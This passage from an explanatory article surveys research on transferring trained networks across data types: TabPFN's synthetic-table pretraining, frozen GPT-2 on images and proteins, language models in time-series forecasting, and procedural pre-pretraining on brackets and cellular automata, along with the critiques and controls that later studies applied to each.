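4. Repeat the calculation for every row, then hide the target in some of the rows.

A transformer reads the whole table and predicts the hidden values. Let D be the complete rows, x\* a row with a hidden target and y\* the correct answer. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log q(y\* | x\*, D), where q is the probability that the network gives. With perfect training, q would equal:

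p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here φ is a process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions from every such process, weighted by how well each process fits the complete rows. No computer can do this exactly for a realistic range of processes, so the network learns an approximation. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million artificial datasets.

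TabPFN's weights stay fixed after training. If the agronomist had measured the leaves instead of photographing them, the model could have read the 500 labelled rows and predicted the labels of the other 100 in one pass, without training on leaves.

The first version of TabPFN handled tables with 1,000 rows and 100 columns. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the company Prior Labs, describes a version that handles up to a million rows and was trained on more than 8 trillion tokens of artificial data. The next version, TabPFN-3.5, came first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). It beat AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models for each dataset, in a fifth of the time. In *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), chemists used the two latest versions to predict the properties of explosives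 and similar materials without changing any of the models' weights.

### A method or knowledge of the world?

TabPFN can't have learned any chemistry from random graphs. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes the weights of such networks as a learned prediction algorithm and a set of general rules of thumb. The facts come from the table the user supplies.

For example, TabPFN-3's last step classifies a new row by comparing it with every labelled row and taking an average of their labels, weighted towards the most similar rows. When given a new table, the network already has a way of judging which rows are similar. Making that judgment may not need much of the network. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes dataset and 0.841 with its depth cut by half.

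Even so, the method contains assumptions about the world. It works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones, as the Seldon report explains. One assumption, built into the graphs, is that each variable depends on some of the others through functions such as smooth curves and steps. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls what the first TabPFN learned from these graphs "transferable causal inductive biases". An earlier study, Mitra, found that the choice of artificial tables affects performance on real ones.

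Most of these assumptions came from people, though. TabPFN-2.5 was poor at rapid oscillations, which have short formulas, so TabPFN-3's developers improved the waves in the generator. They also added tables with patterns in space and time. Neuralk-AI's generator discards tables whose target can't be predicted from the other columns, as people do when they select real datasets.

Some developers add real tables to the training data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists one version, Real-TabPFN, that kept the same architecture and continued training on real tables. Such tables may contain patterns that no generator produces, but TabPFN-3, which trained on none, beat a tuned version of Real-TabPFN-2.5. So a network can do very well without real tables, but the comparison doesn't show that they are useless, because the two models have different architectures.

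In Chollet's terms, TabPFN's main advantage is a prior about how to learn, which he counts as part of intelligence. This prior applies to a very wide range of subjects, as long as somebody has turned the problem into a table with a target column. It is less reliable when the new rows differ from the labelled ones. On BeyondArena, earlier networks of this type did best on datasets of up to 100,000 rows where the test rows were a random sample. Older methods were ahead on very large datasets and on grouped data, where the test rows came from, for example, a hospital that was missing from the training data. TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed both gaps, and it matches the best older methods on grouped data of up to 100,000 rows. Developers achieved part of the improvement by rewriting the generator to produce grouped tables.

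## Moving a trained network to another kind of data

TabPFN learned from artificial tables and then worked on real ones, which are the same kind of data. Some researchers have tried moving networks between less similar kinds of data, for example by applying a network trained on English text to photographs, proteins or electricity demand. Several reported clear benefits, but some of these shrank or disappeared when somebody added a control or tuned the networks more carefully.

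### Reusing modules between Atari games

Before MUiR, Meyerson worked with Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues on *Reuse of Neural Modules for General Video Game Playing* (2015). The team trained networks to play eight Atari games by neuroevolution, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the ones that score well. They then froze each trained network and used it as a module in new networks learning the other seven games. A new network could send signals from its inputs into the module and from the module to its outputs. Evolution set the weights of these connections and could also add neurons, and the team did not specify how the two games were related.

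A network with an extra module has more weights, which might help regardless of what the module has learned. The researchers therefore ran a control with a module of about the same size but with random weights. The table gives average scores, and its last column shows only the best of the seven possible source games.

| Game | From scratch | Random module | Trained module, best source |
|---|---|---|---|
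| Pong | 0.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 |
| Breakout | 31.0 | 35.0 | 30.3 |
| Asterix | 2,800 | 3,217 | 3,355 |
| Bowling | 249.3 | 265.0 | 265.0 |
| Freeway | 31.4 | 31.5 | 32.2 |
| Boxing | 93.9 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,438 | 1,408 | 1,655 |
| Seaquest | 466 | 460 | 975 |

The networks with a trained module scored higher than those trained from scratch on seven of the eight games. They scored higher than the networks with a random module on five games, the same on Bowling, and lower on Pong and Breakout. On Pong, the networks with a random module reached 21, the highest possible score.

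Even five wins out of eight is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best of seven trained modules was compared with the random module on each game. If trained and random modules were equally good, and each setup had the same number of runs, the best of the seven would still win on about seven games out of eight. Seaquest may be the exception, since a module from Space Invaders more than doubled the score there, though a human player scored 20,182.

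Braylan and colleagues also tried to predict, from simple features of the two games, how much a trained module would help compared with a random one. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.53, which is very unlikely to be chance. The best predictor was the complexity of the new game, measured by whether it required things like shooting or long-term planning. If the modules carried specific knowledge from one game to another, the source game should matter a lot too, but the researchers needed more games to work out which sources to choose.

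The games were also fairly similar. People had converted every screen into the same format, a grid showing where each type of object was, and all the games used the same joystick. In the dissertation, Meyerson concludes that a module trained on one task is somewhat general but is limited by having learned in a single setting. The later systems, including MUiR, kept training the shared modules, and their benefits were more consistent.

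### A frozen language model

A better-known experiment moved a network between much less similar kinds of data. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) took a 12-layer GPT-2 trained on text and froze its attention and feed-forward layers, which contain nearly all its weights. For each new task, they trained only an input layer, an output layer, the weights that represent each token's position, and a small set of scaling weights inside the network. For a task with small colour pictures, these were about 0.086 percent of all the weights.

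The frozen network therefore had to relate the parts of a picture to each other using attention that had developed on text.

The tasks varied widely. Two required the network to recall or compare strings of bits. In ListOps, it had to evaluate nested expressions, such as the largest of several numbers, one of which was the smallest of several others. It also had to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures (CIFAR-10), and to predict which of 1,195 shapes a protein folds into. In CIFAR10-LRA, a harder version of the picture task, the pictures were greyscale and arrived one pixel at a time, as a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

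The frozen network did about as well as transformers trained fully on each task. It scored 38.4 percent on ListOps, compared with 38 for the fully trained transformers, and 12.7 percent on proteins, compared with 9. It did worse on CIFAR10-LRA, scoring 38.6 percent compared with 42. Lu and colleagues suggested that attention layers trained on text may have properties suited to "efficient universal computation". If so, a network trained in one domain would already contain most of what is needed in many others.

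However, training all 12 layers on these fairly small datasets was unstable, so most of the fully trained transformers were smaller than GPT-2 and several of their scores came from other papers, which weakens the comparison. When Lu and colleagues unfroze the attention and feed-forward layers of their own network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2 to 32.9 percent. They had left the training settings unchanged, which they acknowledged was not ideal.

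### What tuning changed

In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that the problem was the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The original experiments had used a rate of 0.001 for every task except proteins. Steps of this size can work when training changes only a few small parts of a network, but they may be far too large when it changes all the weights at once.

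Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They used held-out data to pick the best rate for each type of network and ran each setup three times. They also fixed ListOps, because the original software had cut long expressions short and left out the closing brackets, which made many impossible to solve. The new ListOps scores therefore can't be compared with the old ones. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

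| Network | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR10-LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained on text | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| All weights trained, random start | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| All weights trained, pretrained on text | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

With a suitable learning rate, training from scratch beat the frozen language model on all four tasks, and by more than ten points on two. On CIFAR10-LRA, a learning rate of 0.001 was just below the rate at which the fully trained networks collapsed, and any lower rate in the sweep would have reversed the original ranking. On ListOps, the four types of network ranked in a different order at each rate tested between 0.00001 and 0.001.

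So the frozen language model doesn't work well on every kind of data, but pretraining on text did help. Frozen networks pretrained on text were more accurate than frozen random ones on every task, including by 10.5 points on CIFAR10-LRA and 7.2 on ListOps. Most of this advantage disappeared when all the weights were trained on the new data. The pretrained and random starts then did about equally well on ListOps and CIFAR-10, and the pretrained one was ahead by 0.3 points on MNIST. A large gain from text pretraining remained only on CIFAR10-LRA, where it was 5.8 points.

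Only one of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR10-LRA benefited from text pretraining. Both use the same pictures, so what the network learned from text about the pictures' subjects can't explain the difference. Text pretraining also gave the fully trained network no advantage on ListOps, where sequences were up to 2,000 tokens long, so a better ability to relate distant parts of a long sequence may not explain it either. Rothermel and colleagues left open which properties of a task matter. They suggest starting from a language model when trying a new kind of data, then training the whole model.

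### Does the pretraining have to use text?

Lu and colleagues also tried frozen networks with other weights. One was trained only to recall strings of bits, and another was trained on photographs. A third had random weights with the same mean and spread in each layer as the text-trained network, to control for the scale of the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Frozen weights | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR10-LRA | Proteins |
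|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 36.1 | 9.3 |
| Random, with the text-trained scale | 37.4 | 97.2 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 11.0 |
| Trained on bit strings | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 36.7 | 7.8 |
| Trained on photographs | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 7.5 |
| Trained on text | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 38.6 | 12.7 |

Changing only the scale of the random network's weights gave 5.5 of the 6.3 points that text pretraining added on MNIST, about three-quarters of the gain on ListOps, and half of the gain on proteins. It made the random network worse on the two harder picture tasks, so the arrangement of the text-trained weights must have mattered there.

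Lu and colleagues tuned the training settings of their frozen networks only on the protein task, which limits what their results can show. After tuning, the frozen random network reached 98.0 percent on MNIST, only half a point below the text-trained one. But on CIFAR10-LRA, tuning widened the gap between frozen text-trained and random weights from 2.5 points to 10.5. Neither paper reports a tuned version of the scale control on that task, so it's hard to say how much of the larger gap that control would explain.

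The protein results suggest that the kind of data a network was first trained on can matter. Weights learned from text did better on proteins than random weights, but weights learned from photographs did worse. Lu and colleagues speculate that proteins resemble language because both consist of separate units arranged by a kind of grammar. However, the network trained on photographs also had a slightly different architecture.

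Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the same question with an image network in *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer*. They fine-tuned the network separately on each of four tasks, then tested how well its internal features still separated the categories of CIFAR-10. After training on other pictures, including pictures projected onto a sphere, the features separated the categories as well as before or better. They did worse after training on muscle signals, and worst after training on sound recordings. The researchers conclude that a network reuses less of what it has learned when the new domain differs more from the old one.

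This evidence is indirect, because it measures what the network forgot about pictures. A network could benefit from its old features early in training and overwrite them later. But the evidence is consistent with an earlier result that Ma and colleagues cite, in which training from scratch beat ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained model on some distant tasks.

Two studies of reinforcement learning give a stronger reason to doubt that text is special. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour instead of by acting. A transformer can do this by treating the record as a sequence and predicting the next action. *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022) reported that pretraining such transformers on Wikipedia raised their rewards and made training three to six times faster.

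Wang and colleagues (2023) then replaced Wikipedia with artificial data, in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Some of it came from a Markov chain, a random process in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Brief training on these sequences helped more than Wikipedia did. Even symbols drawn independently of each other, which have no order to learn, matched the benefit of text. Networks pretrained on Wikipedia did do better than randomly initialized ones, but the gain didn't require grammar, facts or anything else particular to language.

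### Removing the language model from forecasting systems

The longest dispute is about time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as a city's hourly electricity use. Forecasting the next values is a little like predicting the next word, so researchers have built forecasting systems around language models. Many of these systems did well on standard tests, but they also had new parts besides the language model.

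In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three popular forecasting systems, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll. In each, they removed the language model, or replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, and retrained the rest. They used 13 datasets and two measures of error, for 26 comparisons per system. At least one of the simpler versions beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

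As with the Atari modules, comparing a system with the best of several alternatives favors the alternatives. If all four versions of a system were equally good, one of the three simpler ones would come first in about 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons. The result for OneFitsAll is therefore what we would expect if the language model made no difference, but the language model seems to have made Time-LLM worse. It also greatly increased training time. On weather data, Time-LLM had 6.6 billion weights and took 50 hours to train, whereas the simpler versions had about 245,000 weights and took about two minutes.

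Removing the language model removes both its architecture and everything it learned from text. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on this question mixed. It warns that the experiment no longer measures the value of language pretraining if other parts or the tuning change at the same time.

Tan and colleagues ran a more direct test on CALF, keeping the architecture and replacing the pretrained weights with random ones. Across eight datasets and two measures of error, the network trained from random weights had the lowest error in eight of 16 comparisons. The pretrained network had the lowest error in three comparisons with fine-tuning and five without, and the frozen random network had it in none.

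The detailed results are closer than this count suggests. Training from random weights beat fine-tuning the pretrained network nine times and lost seven times, often by less than one percent. The comparison also isn't fully controlled, because all the weights were trained in the random network, but only small additions to the weights were trained in the pretrained one. With both networks frozen, the pretrained weights were better in 14 of the 16 cases. The tuned GPT-2 experiments showed the same pattern, with text pretraining helping mostly when the network had little opportunity to learn from the new data.

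Tan and colleagues also tried using only 10 percent of each dataset, since pretraining might help most when data are scarce. Time-LLM did better than the version with no language model in seven of 14 comparisons, worse in six and the same in one. For CALF, at least one simpler version did better than the full system in 12 of 14. Shuffling the input measurements also hurt the systems with language models about as much as those without, so the language models did not seem to add any special ability to use order.

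### The replies

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that these tests were too small, because most of the systems had trained on one dataset at a time and some used only part of the language model. They trained a complete GPT-2 on 55 datasets together, then tested it on held-back data from ten of them and on seven other datasets it had never seen.

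In one design that kept the language model frozen, pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17 test datasets, by the researchers' count. But the frozen random network was a weak baseline, since it usually did worse than having no language model at all. A frozen layer of random weights can scramble the signal that the rest of the system uses.

The other design, which trained the whole language model, is the fairer test. The pretrained start did better on seven of the ten familiar datasets and five of the seven new ones. If pretraining made no difference, it would do better on 12 or more of the 17 about 7 percent of the time. The sizes of the differences are more convincing. Pretraining lowered the squared error by 3 to 27 percent where it helped and raised it by 2 to 9 percent where it hurt. The largest gains were on wind and exchange-rate data. Qiu and colleagues found that pretraining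 tended to help with series whose general behaviour changes over time.

The networks also received written descriptions of each dataset, along with statistics about the recent measurements. A network pretrained on English text can already use such a description, while a randomly initialized one has to learn to interpret it from the forecasting data. Leaving the descriptions out made the forecasts noticeably worse, especially on new datasets. Some of the gain from pretraining may therefore have come from understanding the text, and we could learn little from that part about what language and measurements have in common.

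In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained T5, a language model from Google, on a large collection of time series, which contain only numbers. They started from either pretrained or random weights, and tried three model sizes and three ways of turning numbers into tokens, with three runs of each. The pretrained networks ended with a lower error in almost every case. They were still improving when training ended, while the randomly initialized ones had stopped improving early.

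However, being better at language didn't make a network better at forecasting. Flan-T5, a version of T5 with extra training in following instructions, did worse than ordinary T5 throughout, and worse than random weights for the first six million tokens. The researchers also point out that the pretrained networks had seen more data in total. They had not yet controlled for that, so they couldn't say whether the benefit came from structure that text and time series share.

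*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team with three of the same members, used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba. A network that started from random weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps as the pretrained one to reach the same error, but unlike the random networks in the T5 study, it eventually became competitive. This suggests that text pretraining mainly gives a head start. Differences in the model, dataset or training settings could explain why the random networks in the T5 study never caught up.

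To find the source of the head start, Roger and colleagues also calculated the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error on each of 32 time series. In the pretrained network, these directions largely agreed from the first step, so an improvement on one series helped with others. In the random network, they had almost nothing in common until between steps 64 and 256, and the error began to fall only then.

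Another experiment passed Wikipedia articles through the frozen language model and trained a single linear layer to turn its internal activity into curves resembling real time series. Across 1,920 passages, the closest matches to these curves included 686 different real series with the pretrained model, 54 with random weights, and four with random tokens in place of the articles. The results therefore depended on both the pretraining and the text, not on the linear layer alone.

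The researchers also used these curves for forecasting. Given the first half of a real series, they searched 10,000 Wikipedia curves for the closest match and used its second half as the forecast. The average squared error was 16 percent lower than from repeating the last known value, though the method was better in only 37 percent of cases. A library of 10,000 artificial curves might have done as well, since many ordinary processes produce trends and sudden jumps. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effect of what the network learned from the effect of its starting weights' statistics. Shuffling the weights would test this difference.

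### The latest comparisons with random weights

More recent work includes the random-weight comparison in its design. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) describes a system that uses GPT-2 layers to forecast chaotic series, in which tiny differences at the start soon lead to very different outcomes. The system generally forecast better with these layers than with a randomly initialised transformer in their place. A larger language model didn't consistently help, but fine-tuning GPT-2 lowered the long-term errors.

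Together with the T5 and GPT-2 results, this makes it hard to argue that language pretraining never helps with time series. But the most reliable benefit is faster learning, and some of the lasting gains come from studies that haven't yet ruled out extra training data, useful written descriptions or a convenient scale of weights as the cause.

Pretraining on the right kind of data doesn't guarantee a large benefit either. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares seven networks pretrained on time series with randomly initialized networks of the same architecture. All the networks classified time series with their weights frozen. Taken together, the seven pretrained networks had a statistically significant but modest average advantage, and only NuTime had a significant advantage by itself. Older methods that need no large-scale pretraining were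 competitive with all seven.

That result also matters for claims about text. Qiu and colleagues support their case partly by showing that their language-based system beat several networks pretrained only on time series. If such networks are sometimes little better than random ones, beating them is weak evidence that language contributed anything useful. Comparing pretrained and random weights in the same fully trained system is more informative, and the pretrained weights had a much less consistent advantage in that comparison.

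## Training first on abstract data

Text contains facts, grammar, numbers and descriptions of trends, and any of these might help a network that later forecasts electricity demand, so it is hard to tell what the network gains from text. Data from a simple program provide a clearer test. For example, a string of random brackets contains no facts about English, computer code or photographs. If training on brackets first makes a network better at English, the network must have learned some abstract structure or simply reached a better starting point for training.

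Markov-chain sequences are one example of abstract data, and training on them first helped reinforcement learning more than training first on Wikipedia did. Several groups have run similar tests on language models by adding a short first stage of training, which they call procedural pretraining or pre-pretraining.

### Brackets and cellular automata

In a bracket language, every bracket that opens must close, and the last one to open closes first. The string "( { } )" follows this rule and "( { ) }" breaks it. After "( {", the next symbol can be any opening bracket, but the only possible closing bracket is "}". To predict it, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be far back in the string. A looser version, called Shuffle Dyck, also permits "( { ) }", because different types of bracket don't have to nest.

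A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change at once by the same rule. In Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 only if both its neighbours are 1. Starting from 00000001, the rule gives 00000011, then 00000111, 00001101 and 00011111. The network must predict the next row.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a more varied version. Their grids have 12 × 12 cells, each with ten possible values, and a small neural network with random weights serves as the rule. Each sequence has a new random rule, so the language model can't rely on memorising one and has to work out from the earlier grids how the next one will change.

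### Simple skills in tiny networks

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* describes tests on two-layer transformers. The researchers trained each network on one kind of abstract data and then on a separate task. In the retrieval task, for example, the network receives 30 pairs of symbols and has to return the partner of a given symbol. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. "Attention" and "feed-forward" mark runs in which only those layers kept their pretrained weights and the rest started from random ones.

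| Starting weights | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Nested brackets, 16 types | 96.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 95.5 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Removing duplicates, attention | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Rule 110, feed-forward | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
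| Duplicates attention + Rule 110 feed-forward | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

Some of these gains are far too large to be due to chance, but six of the ten kinds of abstract data made sorting worse. Training first on copying lowered the sorting score from 82.7 to 19.9 percent. Whether a first stage of training helps therefore depends on the data.

The scale of the weights can't explain the gain in retrieval either, because shuffling the weights of the best network for that task cut its score from 98.9 percent to 17.2. But scale may explain about two-thirds of the small gain on the task closest to what language models do, which was predicting the last word in snippets of children's stories. Training first on brackets raised accuracy on that task from 40.2 to 41.6 percent, and with shuffled weights it was still 41.1.

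The last row of the table shows a network that combines layers from two others, and the researchers take its good results as a sign that the learned structures are modular. On average, it does better than either source network. However, training on one well-chosen kind of data did about as well as combining two. The network trained on 16 types of bracket averaged 90.9 percent over the four tasks, compared with 89.3 for the combination. On reversed addition, the combined network's lead over random weights is also small compared with the variation between runs.

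### Text, code and mathematics

The January 2026 study *Procedural Pretraining* extended the method to larger models and ordinary data. Most of its models had about 124 million weights. A model trained first on 2.1 million abstract tokens needed 55 percent of the original 655 million tokens of web text to reach the same loss. It needed 67 percent of the original data for code and, after 10.4 million abstract tokens, 86 percent for mathematics problems. At 1.3 billion weights, training on abstract data first lowered perplexity on web text from 28.8 to 27.3.

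The abstract tokens were at most a fraction of a percent of the text in the 124-million-weight runs, so extra training can't explain savings of this size. The researchers also tested whether the benefit came from sharper attention, which focuses on a few tokens. They trained tiny networks from random weights with a penalty that forced three attention heads (separate units in an attention layer) to be equally sharp. These networks did much worse at retrieval than networks that had trained on abstract data.

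However, the shuffled-weight and sharpness controls used only the tiny networks and simple tasks, so they can't rule out the same explanations for the gains on text and code. The researchers also chose the kind, length and amount of abstract data partly by how well the resulting models did on text and code, and the baseline had no such settings to tune.

As a stronger baseline, Lee and colleagues gave some models a first stage of ordinary text instead of automata, with the same number of tokens and the same compute. Their models had 400 million to 3 billion weights. The table shows perplexity for the models with 1.6 billion weights, averaged over four runs. Each first stage had 164 million tokens, and the main training had between 4 and 13 billion.

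| First stage | Web text | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 1.92 | 8.11 |
| Web text | 14.69 | 1.89 | 8.14 |
| Brackets | 14.36 | 1.85 | 7.91 |
| Neural cellular automata | 13.82 | 1.84 | 7.70 |

Training first on automata gave the best results in all three domains, though brackets were almost as good for code. Models trained first on 1.6 billion tokens of text, ten times the amount of automata data, still had about 5 percent higher perplexity on web text than the automata models. The effect on reasoning tests was less consistent. On BigBench-Lite, a varied set of reasoning questions, the automata models scored 36.5 percent with four attempts at each question, compared with 25.9 for the baseline, but with a single attempt they scored 15.0, compared with 15.4 for the baseline.

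Lee and colleagues also tested whether the scale of the weights explained the gain, using a model with 400 million weights. Its perplexity was 17.83 when it started from ordinary random weights and 16.32 when it was first trained on automata. Starting from new random weights with the same basic statistics as the automata-trained ones lowered perplexity only to 17.77, which is 4 percent of the gain from automata.

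### A flaw in the baseline?

That control covered only the weights that carried over from the first stage. The embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, start again from random values when text training begins. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the size of these values mattered.

Stern and colleagues first reproduced one of the automata experiments and found a similar gain, with perplexity 5.4 percent lower. They then made the embeddings' random starting values 50 times smaller. This change alone improved the baseline by 9.0 percent, more than automata had. When both models started with the smaller values, they no longer clearly differed. Much of the original gain therefore probably came from compensating for poor starting values. Automata may still help with the smaller values, because the researchers didn't search again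 for the best amount of automaton data under that setting.

Stern and colleagues also identified a problem with the text baselines. Earlier studies had reset the optimizer, including its running record of recent gradients, between the first stage and the main training. When Stern and colleagues did this with text in both stages, the final loss got worse. This could be why Lee and colleagues' extra text did not improve perplexity on web text.

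With a better baseline, abstract data still helped when there was very little text. In a model with 336 million weights, brackets and automata lowered the loss after 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit disappeared by one billion. When abstract data replaced some of the text training, so that total compute stayed the same, it never lowered the loss. Training again on the same 100 million tokens of text was a better use of the compute.

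*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models and reported more positive results. It compared average scores on ten benchmarks for models of 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights, each trained on four mixtures of text. Training first on Shuffle Dyck brackets raised the average by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 cases. It also beat a first stage of ordinary text in ten of them, typically by about one point. In a longer run with 3 billion weights, the model that started on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the baseline scored 62.0 after 84 billion. At 7 billion weights, the average gain was 0.6 points.

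The researchers ran most of these configurations only once, used the same initialization throughout, and reset the optimizer in the text control too. So the benchmark gains could partly reflect the problems that Stern and colleagues identified. The two studies also measured different things, since Stern and colleagues' main conclusion is about loss rather than benchmark scores. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) adds another reason for caution, because it found that the benefit of bracket languages varied with the natural language, the model size and how the text was split into tokens.

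### Gains that perplexity misses

A model can improve at a particular skill without getting better at predicting text in general. To answer a multi-hop question such as "Where was the director of this film born?", a model has to find the director and then the director's birthplace. Shinnick and colleagues trained models with 135 and 360 million weights, some of them first on stack operations, and then tested them on this skill.

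On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four steps to answer, the smaller model's F1 score rose from 38.1 to 42.0. F1 measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. Two other benchmarks improved by 2.2 and 0.9 points. The loss on text barely changed, and it was slightly worse for the larger model. The gains appeared on questions where each step depends on the one before, with no consistent gain on questions that compare or combine separate facts.

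Replacing the stack with a queue removed the benefit. When the researchers instead kept the stack but scrambled the final list of its contents, most of the benefit remained on two of the three benchmarks. Following the changes to the stack therefore seems to matter more than listing its contents in order.

The weight controls used an artificial task in which the model follows up to four arrows from one symbol to the next. Starting from shuffled or random weights with the same scale as the stack-trained ones helped a little, but the model was far less accurate on long chains than with the stack-trained weights. This is good evidence that stack training taught some structure, though the model had no text training between the stack training and this task. For questions in English, the evidence depends on the comparison with queue training.

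Stack training helped most before training on text, helped less in the middle, and didn't help at all afterwards. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that early abstract training affects how the model learns from everything that follows. The failure afterwards is hard to interpret because the result depended on the size of the training steps. With large steps, late stack training cut the MuSiQue score to 23.6, presumably by damaging what the model had learned from text. With the smallest steps, the score was 37.9, about the same as without stack training, perhaps because the weights hardly changed.

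Stern and colleagues found that models start getting worse at predicting brackets and automata as soon as text training begins. They take this as a sign that the useful structure disappears too. But a model might forget how to predict brackets and still keep a way of looking things up, just as people can forget the songs they learned guitar on and still play. In Shinnick and colleagues' experiments, the advantage on multi-hop questions remained at every point they tested, up to 2.7 billion tokens of text.

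### Attention or feed-forward layers?

If abstract training teaches a general way of tracking and finding things across a sequence, that ability should be mainly in the attention layers, not in the feed-forward layers (also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs).

Lee and colleagues' results fit this. After training models on automata, they reset some of the weights to random values and then trained the models on web text or code. Resetting attention worsened the results most in both cases. Resetting the feed-forward layers made little difference for code and improved the results on web text, so what those layers had learned from automata was hindering learning on web text.

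*Procedural Pretraining* reports nearly the opposite for text. Keeping only the pretrained feed-forward layers worked better than keeping only attention or keeping the whole model. Models with only those layers kept needed 42 percent of the web text to match the baseline, compared with 55 percent for whole-model transfer. For pure code, attention was the better part to keep. For code with comments and for math word problems, keeping both worked best. The researchers had no explanation for why feed-forward layers, where many people think language models store facts, benefit from data that contains no facts.

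The disagreement may arise because Lee and colleagues removed one part at a time, whereas the January study kept only one part. These methods can give different results if the parts depend on each other. In the tiny networks, training on four types of nested bracket raised retrieval to 98.3 percent when the whole network carried over. The attention layers alone gave 11.6 percent and the feed-forward layers alone gave 8.7 percent, about the same as or worse than random weights. Treated as tests of keeping one part, these results would suggest that neither part had learned anything useful, but treated as tests of removing one part, they would suggest that both were essential.

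The source data also differed. The January results for text came from sorting lists, removing duplicates and merging lists. Unlike the automata, these tasks don't require the network to infer a new rule for each sequence. Feed-forward layers might learn something reusable from lists and something specific to grids from automata. Testing this would require using both kinds of data and both ways of removing parts in the same model, with the same text. So far, the results don't support a general claim that the transferable learning is in the attention layers or that it is in the feed-forward layers.

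### One mechanism or several?

Induction heads are a plausible candidate for a single general mechanism. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came next. If "Miikkulainen" followed "Risto" earlier in the text, the head helps predict "Miikkulainen" the next time "Risto" appears. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many heads with this kind of matching in automata-trained models as in random ones.

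In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) went further and moved an induction circuit between models. They first trained a model on ordinary text, then reset its embeddings and output layer so that no knowledge of particular words could carry over directly. Copying only the induction circuit into a randomly initialized model gave about 80 percent of the full benefit of pretraining after 30 million words of further training. Replacing the circuit in the pretrained model with random weights removed almost all of the benefit. A circuit they built by hand, with no information about language, gave the full benefit.

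This is a clear case of a reusable part, since the researchers both removed it and moved it. But models learn this part from text anyway, and the advantage faded as the baseline formed its own circuit. By 300 million words, the best model trained on Shuffle Dyck was the better starting point, so brackets seem to provide something else that lasts longer.

Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that this is the ability to find a specific earlier position in a long text. Training on brackets made models better at repeating earlier word lists in all 12 of the main comparisons, but didn't reliably improve grammar. Training on automata helped about as much, while training on removing duplicates, which doesn't require finding a particular position, lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. The results from the tiny networks fit this explanation less well, because attention layers trained to remove duplicates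 were excellent at retrieval, and training on Shuffle Dyck barely helped.

Data from the task of removing duplicates was also among the best for text in the January study. One possible explanation is the amount of abstract data. The January study used a few million abstract tokens, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion. The January study also found that this task helped less once the network had learned it too well.

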